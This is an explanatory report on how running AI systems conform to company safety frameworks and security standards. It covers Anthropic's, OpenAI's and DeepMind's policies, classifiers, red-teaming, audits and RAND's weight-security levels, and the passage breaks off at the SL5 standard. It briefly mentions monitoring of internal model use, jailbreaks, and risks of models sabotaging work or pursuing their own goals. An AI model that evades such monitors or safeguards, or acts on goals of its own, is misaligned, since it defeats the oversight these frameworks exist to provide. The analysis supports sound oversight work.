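# What it means for a running AI system to conform to a safety framework or security standard

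## Safety frameworks, security standards and the meaning of conformance

A safety framework is an AI company's own policy linking dangerous capabilities in a model to the protections the company will apply. A security standard is a list of requirements, usually written by an outside body, for protecting a system against theft, tampering and misuse. A system conforms to either document when it meets the requirements in it. Conformance is harder to judge for a system in daily use than for one in a test environment, because the company keeps changing the software while customers are using it.

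The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2023) is an early safety framework that took effect on 19 September 2023. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, based the policy's AI Safety Levels (ASLs) loosely on the US biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. A model reaches ASL-3 if, among other triggers, access to it would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse beyond what search engines and textbooks already allow. Anthropic must then make its security strong enough that attackers without state backing are unlikely to steal the model. Before release, expert testers must also try and fail to get seriously dangerous help from it. If Anthropic cannot meet the requirements for a level, it commits to pausing training or delaying release.

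ISO/IEC 27001 is a familiar international standard for managing information security. An organisation that adopts it must assess its security risks, choose measures against them (called controls) and audit itself at planned intervals. In an AI company, one control might be the rule Anthropic planned in 2024 that nobody can access its models without a hardware key, a stated reason and a colleague's approval. Frameworks and standards overlap, since a framework can contain its own security requirements. The practical difference is that a company writes its own framework and can revise it, but must accept an outside standard as written.

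Safety frameworks began as a voluntary practice. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, first suggested such policies, and Anthropic describes itself as the first major AI company to publish one. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, according to the UK government, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments and agreed to publish frameworks if they had not already. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived by AGORA, also commits them to explain "how, if at all" outsiders help assess whether they adhere to their frameworks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, now legally requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. Similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027, and the Illinois law adds independent audits, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

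### The parts of a running system

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, which determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Many security requirements concern the weights because anyone who copies them can run the model without its safeguards. A blocking classifier is a separate model that scores what users send and what the main model writes, and stops whatever it scores as dangerous. In the design Anthropic described in 2024, the classifier updates its score as the main model writes, so the system can cut an answer off partway.

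Red-teaming means attacking a system to find out where it fails. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised that its ASL-3 models would pass red-teaming, which is a much stronger commitment than promising only to do it. The company expected this red-teaming to take world-class experts at least many dozens of hours per topic.

A company deploys a model externally when it offers the model to customers, directly or through partners such as cloud providers, and internally when it uses the model itself, for instance in research or in training other models. Documents differ on whether "deployment" includes internal use. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute, defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, whereas Anthropic's 2023 deployment measures for ASL-3 also covered outputs produced inside the company. A company that says "our safeguards cover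 every deployment" would therefore be promising more under Anthropic's usage than under California's.

### Conformance and who assesses it

Engineers and trade officials have a settled vocabulary for checking things against requirements. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), or ISO/IEC 17000, defines conformity assessment as the "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled". A specified requirement is a stated need or expectation, whether detailed or general. The object of the assessment can be a product, service, system, organisation or claim. The standard includes a note that it does not define conformity itself. A workable definition of conformance for an AI system in use is the fulfilment of stated requirements by a named system, within a stated boundary and over a stated period.

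Fulfilling requirements is different from demonstrating that they are fulfilled. A system can conform without anyone having checked it, and a company can be wrong when it sincerely states that its system conforms. ISO/IEC note that even a well-founded statement of conformity gives no legal guarantee by itself.

The same vocabulary sorts assessments by who carries them out:

- A first-party assessment comes from the provider of the system. If the provider then issues a statement that the requirements are met, the statement is a declaration.
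- A second-party assessment comes from somebody with a user's interest in the system, such as a customer. Regulators that protect consumers or the public also belong here.
- A third-party assessment comes from somebody who is independent of the provider and has no user interest. The resulting statement is a certification.

Control determines whether work is first-party, so an outside consultant who acts for the provider and under its control is still doing first-party work. The same applies to an "external" red team that a company hires and directs.

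Anthropic's Transparency Hub, a web page last updated in July 2026, contains examples of two of these. Most of the page is a declaration, in which Anthropic describes how it is meeting, or working towards, its voluntary commitments. The page also mentions a certification to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems. The assessor for that certification is independent, but assesses how the company manages AI, so a customer cannot infer from the certificate that a particular classifier was working on a given day.

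Independent assessment is valuable, but a first-party assessment can still reveal failures. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its Responsible Scaling Policy and reported several shortfalls, including a round of model tests completed three days after the three-month deadline. Outsiders could hardly have discovered that delay, and they had no way of knowing whether the list of shortfalls was complete.

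### The five parts of a claim

Suppose that an AI company announces: "Every request to this model is screened." To be checkable, the claim needs five parts, namely a system, a boundary, a requirement, a period and evidence. For an imaginary company they might look like this:

| Part | Filled in for the invented claim |
|---|---|
| System | Version 4.1 of the model, with version 7 of its blocking classifier |
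| Boundary | All requests from customers, through the company's app, its programming interface and two cloud resellers; staff use is outside |
| Requirement | The classifier scores each request before the user sees any answer, and blocks those above a fixed score |
| Period | 1 April to 30 June 2026 |
| Evidence | A log of all incoming requests, which an outside auditor matches one by one with the classifier's log |

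Without a specified system, "this model" could refer to any of several models. A company may serve old and new versions at the same time, or keep a product's name while replacing the classifier behind it. An auditor who examined version 6 of the classifier in March would know little about version 7 in May.

The boundary determines which requests "every" includes. Suppose 100 million requests reach the model during the quarter, 3 million of them from the company's own staff, and the classifier works on all the customer traffic and none of the staff traffic. Coverage, the share of traffic on which the control actually works, is 100% if the boundary includes only customers and 97% if it also includes staff. Both figures are accurate, but a reader who doesn't know the boundary can't tell which one the company means. In 2023, for example, Anthropic stated that a classifier was checking prompts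 and answers on its Claude.ai site, on its own API and at its distribution partners, but in a footnote it reserved the option to switch this off in a very limited number of extremely low-risk cases involving its own personnel.

"Screened" is too vague to test until someone specifies what it requires. Anthropic's 2024 plan included both real-time classifiers and slower monitoring that examines answers afterward. A company could call either one screening, but only a real-time classifier can stop a dangerous answer before the user reads it. A classifier that scored everything and blocked nothing would arguably count too. Published frameworks are often similarly ambiguous. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assessed twelve companies' documents, found commitments so vague that it was difficult to determine whether the companies had kept them.

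The claim that every request is screened needs dates. If a faulty update disabled the classifier for nine hours on 12 May, the claim would be true on 11 May and 13 May but false for the quarter as a whole. The control would have worked for 99.6% of the quarter, which may or may not be good enough, but it isn't "every request". A company that says "is screened" without dates can answer a question about May by describing how the system works today.

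If the evidence is missing, the claim may still be true, but outsiders have to trust the company. The kind of evidence also matters. If a classifier writes its own log, every request in the log will have a score, even if other requests bypassed the classifier, because those requests were never logged. Detecting them requires comparing the log with a separate count of requests entering the system.

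### Certifying a service that changes daily

The vocabulary of conformity assessment grew out of certificates for manufactured goods, as ISO/IEC note in their introduction. To certify a kettle, for example, a laboratory tests a few samples. The certificate can also cover untested kettles, because the factory keeps making the same design and each kettle stays the same after it leaves the factory.

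A hosted AI service lacks this stability because the provider can replace the model, the classifier or the software that routes requests between them, and customers may not notice. Some of these changes are needed to keep the system safe. Anthropic, for example, planned in 2024 to update its classifiers regularly as people found new ways around them, and a classifier that never changed would be a worse safeguard. A certificate may therefore no longer describe the running system a few days after it is issued, even if every change was an improvement.

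Conformity assessment has tools for objects that change. Surveillance means systematically repeating the assessment so that the statement of conformity stays valid. The body that issued the statement can also suspend it, for all or part of its scope, or withdraw it. These tools only help if the repeat checks keep pace with the changes. If a service changes every day, an annual visit leaves many versions unexamined. ISO/IEC also distinguish verification, which can confirm claims about what has already happened, from validation, which can confirm that claims about future use are plausible. An assessor can verify that a company screened last quarter's requests, but can at most find its promise to screen next quarter's plausible.

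The requirements can also change. Anthropic lists eight versions of its policy between September 2023 and May 2026, four of them from 2026. A May 2025 revision removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that the ASL-3 security measures had to withstand. An unchanged security system that such an insider could defeat might therefore have fallen short of the policy before the revision and met it afterward, so a claim of conformance to a framework has to name the version.

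### Good design and working operation

Long before AI companies did, accountants who audit computer services faced the question of what date or period their findings cover. In the United States they usually use the SOC 2 report, which covers a service company's controls for matters such as security and confidentiality. The report combines two of the roles described above. The company's management asserts that its controls are sound, and an independent accountant gives an opinion on that assertion, as the Journal of Accountancy explains. According to Wolters Kluwer (2022), a Type 1 report describes the controls as of a single date, while a Type 2 report covers a period, usually six to twelve months.

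In a Type 1 report, the accountant can judge whether the controls are well designed and in place. For the imaginary company, the accountant would read the routing software on 1 April and confirm that every path from a customer to the model runs through the classifier. A Type 2 report also covers operating effectiveness, which is whether the controls worked consistently throughout the period. The company has to prove this from records it kept during that time, and Cloud Security Alliance's *Appraising Operating Effectiveness of Controls for Your SOC 1 or 2 Audit* stresses the importance of keeping them. A Type 1 report would miss the nine-hour failure in May because the accountant checked the controls six weeks earlier.

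Consistent operation cannot make up for a bad design, however. If the classifier recognised dangerous requests only in English, it could run without a break for a year, with perfect-looking records, and miss every dangerous request in Korean.

A Type 2 audit can also miss things, because auditors often work from samples. *SOC 2 Type 1 vs Type 2*, a guide from the audit firm KirkpatrickPrice, describes fieldwork on a sample of days across the period. If an auditor picked 25 of the quarter's 91 days at random, the chance of including 12 May would be about 27%. This kind of sampling suits controls that fail often or for long stretches, but it can easily miss a failure that lasts only one day. An AI service has an advantage over a business that runs on paper forms, because its software can log every request. The auditor can then compare the two logs for the whole quarter and find the missing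 nine hours as a block of requests without scores.

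## What company safety frameworks require of a deployed system

An auditor who finds nine hours of requests that a classifier failed to score still has to show which requirement this violated. Many sentences in company safety frameworks describe plans or methods, which gives the auditor no requirement to apply. The others bind the company in different ways, so the same classifier failure can breach one framework but only trigger a reporting duty under another.

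### Four kinds of requirement

The binding sentences fall into four kinds, depending on whether the company promises a control, an outcome, a procedure or an argument.

A control requirement obliges the company to have a particular measure in place. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, commits the company to maintaining protections that include bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting ways around the safeguards. If Anthropic closed the bounty programme without replacing it, it would break this commitment, and outsiders would probably notice. Compliance with a requirement to have a classifier is harder to check, because unless the requirement specifies coverage, a company can argue that a classifier covering 90% of requests satisfies it.

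An outcome requirement specifies what the controls must achieve. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires that safeguards on dangerously capable models "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before the company deploys those models. OpenAI could break this requirement with every control running if the controls were too weak, and could still meet it after losing a control for a day if other layers held. Compliance is hard to verify because logs don't measure the level of risk, and the harms are so rare that a year without an incident is weak evidence that the safeguards are sufficient.

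Procedural requirements are the easiest to check. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, had to re-approve certain safeguards at least once a year. Compliance with this requirement depended on whether they gave the approval on time, not on how well the safeguards worked. Anthropic committed a similar breach in 2024, when it finished model tests three days late.

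An argument requirement obliges the company to argue that its system is safe enough. A company that produces no argument clearly breaks the requirement. It is harder to decide whether a bad argument meets it, because somebody has to judge how strong the argument is, and in these frameworks that is nearly always the company's own leadership. Arguments also rest on facts about the running system. Suppose a company argues in March that misuse is unlikely because a classifier checks every answer, and the classifier fails in May. The argument no longer supports its conclusion, but the company can say that it complied by making the argument, unless the framework also requires it to keep the argument up to date.

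### The ASL-3 standards of May 2025

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy took effect in May 2025, the same month the company first activated its ASL-3 protections. It had two ASL-3 standards, one against misuse and one against theft of the model's weights. Both applied to any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic had to meet only the theft standard, but it also required a written case about the risk of the model pursuing its own goals.

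To meet the Deployment Standard, Anthropic had to show that it was robust to "persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question". The standard set seven criteria for this, starting with threat modelling. For that criterion, Anthropic had to make a "compelling case" that it had sufficiently mapped the ways someone could misuse the system catastrophically, and it had to update the map over time. An unforeseen attack would count against the case, although the word "sufficiently" allows for some.

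The next criterion, defence in depth, means using several protections so that one can catch what another misses. This comes close to requiring a control, but Anthropic named no particular layer. It gave the example of refusal techniques with high overall recall, the share of dangerous requests that the safeguards catch. A system with a single layer would clearly fail this criterion, but a system with four layers might pass even if one had been off for a month.

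The red-teaming criterion required Anthropic to run tests, and the tests had to show that realistic attackers were "highly unlikely to be able to consistently elicit" information that greatly increased their ability to cause a catastrophe. A successful attack doesn't breach the criterion if the attacker can't repeat it, or if it yields only information found in a textbook. In a footnote, Anthropic declined to set the number of testing hours, the testers' level of access or a pass mark, although in 2023 it had given an expected number of hours. The criterion covers only "generally accessible systems", which excludes tools that only staff can use.

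Anthropic also had to show that it would find and fix jailbreaks (prompts or techniques that get around the safeguards) quickly enough that the system as a whole did not meaningfully help an attacker. Anthropic set no deadline in hours or days, so whether a jailbreak that stayed open for a week broke this criterion would depend on what people could do with it in that time.

The fifth criterion, monitoring, is probably the most useful for a running system. It required Anthropic to specify in advance what evidence would show that the system was operating within the accepted range of risk, and to define a process for reviewing the system's performance at reasonable intervals. In effect, the company had to write its own conformance test. Outsiders with a copy of the test could apply it to whatever data the company released, but the criterion does not require the company to publish it.

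The last two criteria cover trusted users and partners' environments. Anthropic could give trusted users a version of the model with reduced safeguards if it set criteria for doing so and demonstrated that other controls, such as vetting and log retention, gave equivalent assurance. It could therefore switch off a classifier for a vaccine laboratory, for example, and still meet the standard, but an informal exemption with no replacement controls would violate the standard. Anthropic also had to document how its models would meet all the criteria in environments run by partners, such as cloud providers.

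The Security Standard required Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". These attackers include criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, ordinary employees, and state hackers who use broad, untargeted techniques. The policy excludes state programmes that specifically target Anthropic and roughly ten non-state groups with comparable resources. This version newly excludes "sophisticated" insiders, meaning people who have standing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access.

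This standard has four criteria. Anthropic had to model the threats using good practice, such as MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. It also had to align its security with established frameworks, and it gave some detail about access controls, trusted software and hardware, monitoring and staffing. But it introduced much of this detail with the words "we expect". For example, it expected to need 5–10% of its employees in security and related work. This is the most easily checked number in either standard, but a company that fell short of it could say that its expectation had been wrong.

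The audit criterion is similarly weak because it only required Anthropic to "develop plans" for audits and for sharing the findings with management. Anthropic expected the audits to include sampling the operating effectiveness of its controls, as in a Type 2 report. The final criterion repeats the rule on partners' environments.

None of the eleven criteria requires Anthropic to run a classifier on every request, so the imaginary company's claim that "every request to this model is screened" is stricter than ASL-3 in that respect. A classifier becomes binding indirectly, through the Safeguards Report in which Anthropic had to describe its measures and argue that they met the standard. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decided whether they did. If the report relied on a classifier covering all public traffic, a gap in coverage would undermine the basis for that decision.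 An outsider who had only the policy could not tell whether the gap mattered.

### Anthropic's policy since July 2026

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. The company still uses the term ASL-3 for its existing protections, but it no longer specifies lists of controls for future models, an approach it now considers "overly rigid". Instead, a table lists, for each dangerous capability, what Anthropic plans to do itself and what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic does not commit to following the industry recommendations on its own, because its competitors might not follow them.

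For models that could help people with basic training to make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises to "maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections. These include blocking classifiers at least as robust as the initial Constitutional Classifiers it built for this purpose. Because the promise compares new classifiers with old ones, an assessor would have to run the same attacks on both, or find good records of how the old ones performed.

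Anthropic adds that "specifics may change" as long as the measures remain equally or more robust. It could presumably end the bug bounty if better internal testing made up for the loss. How the promise applies to coverage is less clear. If Anthropic made its classifier twice as good at catching dangerous requests but ran it on only 95% of traffic, an attacker who found the other 5% would face no classifier. The promise is most naturally read as ruling this out, since having no classifier can't be as robust as having one. But the policy gives no figure for coverage, and Anthropic could argue that its protection had improved on average.

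Anthropic expects to meet the industry recommendations for these models continuously, but says it "cannot make guarantees" because attackers keep adapting. This disclaimer would cover a new jailbreak but not a classifier that Anthropic's own engineers had misconfigured, because the promise to maintain the protections doesn't depend on what attackers do.

Under Anthropic's industry recommendations, a developer "should make a strong argument" that using the model or stealing its weights will not make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic lists measures that this will "likely require", such as restrictions that are hard to jailbreak reliably. It acknowledges that developers may disagree widely about what counts as good risk assessment, and it would prefer outside bodies to judge the arguments.

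A weak argument does not normally breach the policy, because the industry column contains recommendations. Anthropic does commit to having a strong argument in some scenarios. If it has, or is about to have, a model that could automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument. Outside such cases, quoting the industry column as Anthropic's commitment overstates what the company has promised. For example, for models that could help a well-funded team create new biological weapons, the industry column recommends security around SL4 on RAND's five-level scale, while Anthropic plans protection at least as strong as ASL-3.

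The most important rule for a running system is in the section on Risk Reports, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. When a report describes current or imminent protections, Anthropic must either follow that description or "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations". It should also make a strong attempt to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase risk.

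Anthropic breaks this rule if its practice departs from the description in a noteworthy way and it does not report the departure, so a failed safeguard is not in itself a breach. The word "track" arguably also requires Anthropic to notice failures. Anthropic decides what is noteworthy, at least initially, though the rule explicitly includes temporary deviations.

The public can also learn of a failure months after it happens, even if Anthropic follows the rule exactly. Each report covers the situation on a date up to 30 days before publication, and the next report may come six months later. If a classifier stops working the day after the first report's coverage date, the public might not hear about it for seven months.

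The match-or-report rule makes the Risk Report the detailed specification for the running system, so an assessor needs the latest report as well as the policy. The policy also provides for a third-party review about once a year, but the review checks only whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, not whether the protections worked.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025, tracks three areas in which a model could contribute to severe harm: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. A High model significantly increases an existing danger, for instance by helping novices make known biological weapons. A Critical model creates a danger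 with no ready precedent, for instance by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new biological weapon. High models need appropriate security controls during development and safeguards against misuse or misbehaviour before deployment, with some differences between areas. Critical models also need safeguards during development.

OpenAI doesn't define how much risk can remain for safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" it. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes that assessment based on the model's capabilities, the safeguards and the risk that other companies' models already pose. The group makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the decision. Leadership could therefore deploy a model against the group's advice and still follow the procedure.

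Zach Stein-Perlman, a critic of AI companies' safety practices, argued in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025) that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", since sufficiently minimising risk would be the right standard for any dangerous capability. He is right about that standard, but the framework also contains a more testable requirement. For each safeguard, OpenAI must choose a measure of how well it works and a threshold it should reach. A safeguard that measured below its threshold would be much better evidence of a breach than a general complaint about risk. Outsiders can use this evidence only if OpenAI publishes the thresholds, and the framework allows it to redact or summarise what it discloses about safeguards.

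After deployment, the duties become lighter. If OpenAI finds reasonable evidence that safeguards are not working as expected, it must check the evidence and review whether the safeguards are still sufficient, but it has no explicit duty to restore them within a set time or to withdraw the model. OpenAI may also lower its requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm the other developer's release and judge that lowering the requirements will not meaningfully raise overall risk. It must then acknowledge the change publicly, stay more protective than the other developer and share information that supports this claim.

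OpenAI's rules for Critical models had their first real test in 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, an upcoming model, and was pausing internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security controls. By 1 September, it had concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk. OpenAI released Astra two days later, along with its *Safety overview* (2026).

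Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI must "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Whether it complied depends on what counts as specifying. In its August and September posts, OpenAI described measures including isolated test environments, encryption and universal monitoring. It also held back some training, but smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls. It restarted a large training run on 28 August. If describing the measures for one model is enough, OpenAI can say it met the condition. But the 2025 wording suggests a general standard, written in advance, that could also apply to the next model. The framework doesn't settle where the specification must appear or who must approve it, so a breach would be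 hard to prove.

OpenAI does not appear to have issued the new version. It announced on 18 August 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, that it would "evolve" the framework to bring its new safeguards together. Two weeks later, its *Path to Astra* still linked to the announcement of the 2025 version. In late September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was "working on a framework to codify these practices". Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November 2026, describes safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal use and then to public release, but does not announce a new framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is a separate document, written for legal compliance.

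Some of OpenAI's most precise requirements are in its blog posts. In August, OpenAI required monitoring for all use of Astra with tools inside the company, including training and evaluation. If the monitors flag a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. Otherwise, they should pause the activity. An auditor could check compliance with this rule against logs, but could hardly do so for a phrase like "sufficiently minimize". However, OpenAI can change a practice described in a blog post without revising its framework.

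The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose a risk of severe harm without further safeguards. Before launching a model that has reached a relevant level, the company reviews a safety case, a structured argument that it has reduced the risks to a manageable level. It extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that reach its capability levels for AI research. Launching such a model without the review would breach the procedure, but the quality of the safety case is a matter of judgement.

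### Internal use, suppliers and exceptions

Running systems tend to differ from a simple description in the same few ways, which Anthropic's two policies and OpenAI's framework treat differently.

| | Anthropic, May 2025 | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The Deployment Standard includes staff, but the red-teaming criterion covers only generally accessible systems | Risk Reports cover internal models that pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than earlier models | High cyber models need safeguards against misaligned behaviour before large-scale internal use; Critical models need safeguards during development |
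| Suppliers and partners | Anthropic must document how models meet the criteria in partners' environments | No separate criterion; the Responsible Scaling Officer reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy | No separate rule in the main text; a significant change in deployment conditions can require a new assessment |
| Trusted users exempt from safeguards | Allowed if Anthropic sets criteria and other controls give equivalent assurance | Access controls for exempt users are among the protections to maintain | OpenAI may argue that the people with access will not misuse the model |
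| Temporary exceptions | The chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer may approve interim measures that give the same assurance | Anthropic must track and report noteworthy deviations | OpenAI must review whether safeguards suffice if evidence suggests they are failing |

If the imaginary company's nine-hour classifier failure had happened at Anthropic under the 2025 policy, Anthropic would arguably have needed an interim measure of equal strength, such as blocking the model's answers or switching to a less capable model for dangerous subjects. Anthropic wrote that rule for models whose safeguards were not ready yet, so it may not apply to an outage. Under the July 2026 policy, Anthropic would have to report the failure if it was noteworthy. If the same failure happened at OpenAI, the company would have to confirm that the classifier had failed and review whether the remaining safeguards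 were enough.

The share of traffic screened by a classifier is harder to interpret when some users are exempt. A figure of 98% may be what the company intended, if the other 2% comes from laboratories approved to use the system without the classifier, or it may result from a routing error that left ordinary customers' traffic unscreened. An assessor can tell which only by comparing the unscreened requests with a list of approved exemptions, which the company must have kept at the time.

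### Precise and flexible wording

Precise requirements can become outdated quickly. Besides the late tests, Anthropic reported in 2024 that it had replaced some placeholder test tasks with ones it considered better, although on one reading the policy required a formal amendment first. Its tests in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold safety margin for further scaling that the policy called for, and it admitted that it could not confidently predict such a margin with its techniques. Anthropic concluded that it needed more flexible policies and needed to track compliance better. It extended the interval between tests from three months to six and replaced the fixed margin with informal estimates.

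These are reasonable grounds for changing a rule, since forcing a company to run an inferior test because an old document names it would make nobody safer. Anthropic has since had similar trouble with its policy's threshold for automated AI research, which it defined in February 2026 and redefined in April and July. By contrast, OpenAI did not have to amend the phrase "sufficiently minimize" to cover Astra, a model far more capable than any it had when it wrote the phrase.

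Wording that fits every model is durable, but it gives outsiders little to test. Anthropic's three-day delay counted as a shortfall only because the policy specified three months. If the policy had required tests "at reasonable intervals", Anthropic would have had no shortfall to report, even with the same delay.

The match-or-report rule is a possible compromise, because the policy can stay general while each Risk Report gives details that Anthropic updates every few months. This works only if the reports are specific. If a report describes a classifier that blocks dangerous answers on all customer traffic, including traffic through cloud partners, a nine-hour failure of that classifier is a deviation that Anthropic may have to disclose. If the report mentions only "classifiers that help to prevent misuse", the same failure may not contradict it. Anthropic chooses the wording, and the more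 precisely it describes its protections, the more deviations it may have to report.

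## What security standards require: security levels and lists of controls

A company that adopts an outside security standard does not choose its wording. The standard may name the attacker that a system must withstand, or list the controls that the system's owner must install. For a bank vault, it could require a door that keeps professional burglars out for an hour, or a door made of 30 centimetres of steel. The first requirement matches the purpose of a vault, but it is hard to check without having skilled people try to break in. The second is easy to check by measuring the door, but burglars may still be able to get through it.

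Anthropic's ASL-3 Security Standard mostly specifies which attackers to defend against. RAND's security levels, the most widely used scale for protecting model weights, each specify a type of attacker and a list of security measures.

### RAND's five levels

The American nonprofit research organisation RAND set out the levels in its report *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). By then, several AI companies had promised to match their security to the dangers of their models but had not defined concrete measures. The levels cover only the theft of weights, so a high level does not show that a blocking classifier stops dangerous answers. In July 2026, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* added five parallel levels for protecting the techniques used to build models, which an employee can reveal in a brief conversation.

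To develop the original levels, RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies. It sorted attackers into five classes, OC1 to OC5, by their "operational capacity", which includes their money, skills, staff and existing access. Each class can do everything the classes below it can do.

RAND then listed 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting at the weights. They range from guessing passwords and bribing employees to picking up electromagnetic emissions from computers and seizing the building by military force. Attackers have already used the vast majority of them.

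The experts estimated how feasible each attack was for each class on a scale from 1 to 5, assuming the victim was an average technology company with only basic security. Eight of the attacks were probably infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5, so a company that plans only for criminals might never prepare for them.

Finally, RAND wrote a benchmark for each level, a list of the measures it estimated to be the minimum for stopping that class of attacker. As a rule, a measure belongs to the lowest level whose attackers could feasibly carry out the attack it blocks. The benchmarks are cumulative, so SL3 includes everything in SL1 and SL2.

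| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Examples of measures in the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Multifactor authentication; a log of who accesses sensitive assets |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, never on staff laptops; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Software interfaces that make weights hard to copy; a programme against insider threats; two independent layers of security |
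| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; attempts by testers to steal the weights; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for stored weights; eight independent layers |

RAND defines SL5 more cautiously than the lower levels. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" the attackers specified for its level, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to" thwart most of them. In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

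### Why the measures do not prove that an attacker would fail

A company could install every measure in RAND's SL4 benchmark and still lose its model weights to an OC4 attacker. RAND describes its benchmarks as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime".

The benchmarks are based on expert judgement. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, and disagreed most about the strongest attackers. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. If the second group is right, a company that completed the SL5 list would still not have SL5 security.

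The list of attacks is also incomplete. RAND assumes that capable states have methods unknown to security experts, because most of these states' operations never become public. Strong protection against one known attack also doesn't make up for weak protection against another. For example, an extra, poorly protected copy of the weights can undermine an otherwise excellent defence.

The experts scored the chance that a single operation would succeed, so their scores do not account for repeated attempts. Suppose, for illustration, that a system stops 90% of the operations against it. It would "likely thwart" any one of them, but the chance that at least one of ten independent operations succeeded would be about 65%. RAND's definition of OC4 includes states that can run more than 100 such operations a year, though not all against the same target.

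Attackers also improve while the list stays the same. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, the report's lead author, expects AI models to increasingly empower attackers with fewer resources. A criminal group in 2026 may therefore be able to do what the experts in 2024 thought only states could do. If so, meeting the SL3 benchmark no longer provides SL3 security.

The benchmarks are more useful for finding weaknesses. A company may have good reasons to replace a measure with something equivalent, but if it falls short on many of the measures at a level, it probably can't stop the attackers that level is meant to stop.

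### Control catalogues and overlays

Governments and large companies more often work from catalogues of controls. The best known is Special Publication 800-53 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). US federal agencies generally follow a NIST process that calls for implementing controls from this catalogue, according to MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government.

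The catalogue groups controls into families and gives each one a code. SC-7, for example, is the boundary protection control in the System and Communications Protection family. A number in brackets marks an enhancement, so SC-7(10) is a more specific control for preventing exfiltration, the unauthorised removal of data.

Many controls contain blanks for the organisation to fill in. SC-7(10) requires an organisation to prevent exfiltration and to test for it at an "organization-defined frequency". Until that frequency is set, an assessor can't tell whether a test is late. Gouvernement du Québec's *Prévention de l'exfiltration* (2026), a version of this control, requires a test every year or after any significant change. Another organisation could write "every five years" and still conform to the catalogue, so a statement that a company "meets SP 800-53" means little without the completed text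 of its controls.

Few organisations need the whole catalogue, so they usually start from a baseline, which is a set of controls already selected for a certain kind of system. FedRAMP High, for example, is a demanding baseline for cloud services that the US government uses. ATO Pathways' *SC-7.10*, an online copy of the control, lists SC-7(10) as part of that baseline. RAND's SL4 benchmark includes compliance with FedRAMP High, so a security level defined by the attackers it should withstand also relies partly on a catalogue of controls.

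An overlay adapts controls to a particular technology or threat. It fills in some of the blanks and adds guidance, but the original text still applies. An overlay for AI might specify that "information" includes model weights, or that "malicious code" includes training data poisoned to corrupt a model.

NIST also publishes a companion guide for assessors, SP 800-53A, which NIST (2022) describes as a way to verify that controls are implemented, meet their objectives and achieve the desired security outcomes. *800-53a*, a set of online notes on the guide, explains that assessors have three methods: examining documents and records, interviewing people, and testing mechanisms. A company that shows only its written policy has therefore provided just part of the evidence.

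### The SL5 Standard for AI Security

In March 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues at the SL5 Task Force published *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, an overlay that tries to turn RAND's highest security level into specific controls. The task force is a nonprofit project that worked with security staff from AI companies, data centre operators and government specialists. Senior security officers at Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, although the document notes that contributors do not necessarily endorse all of it.

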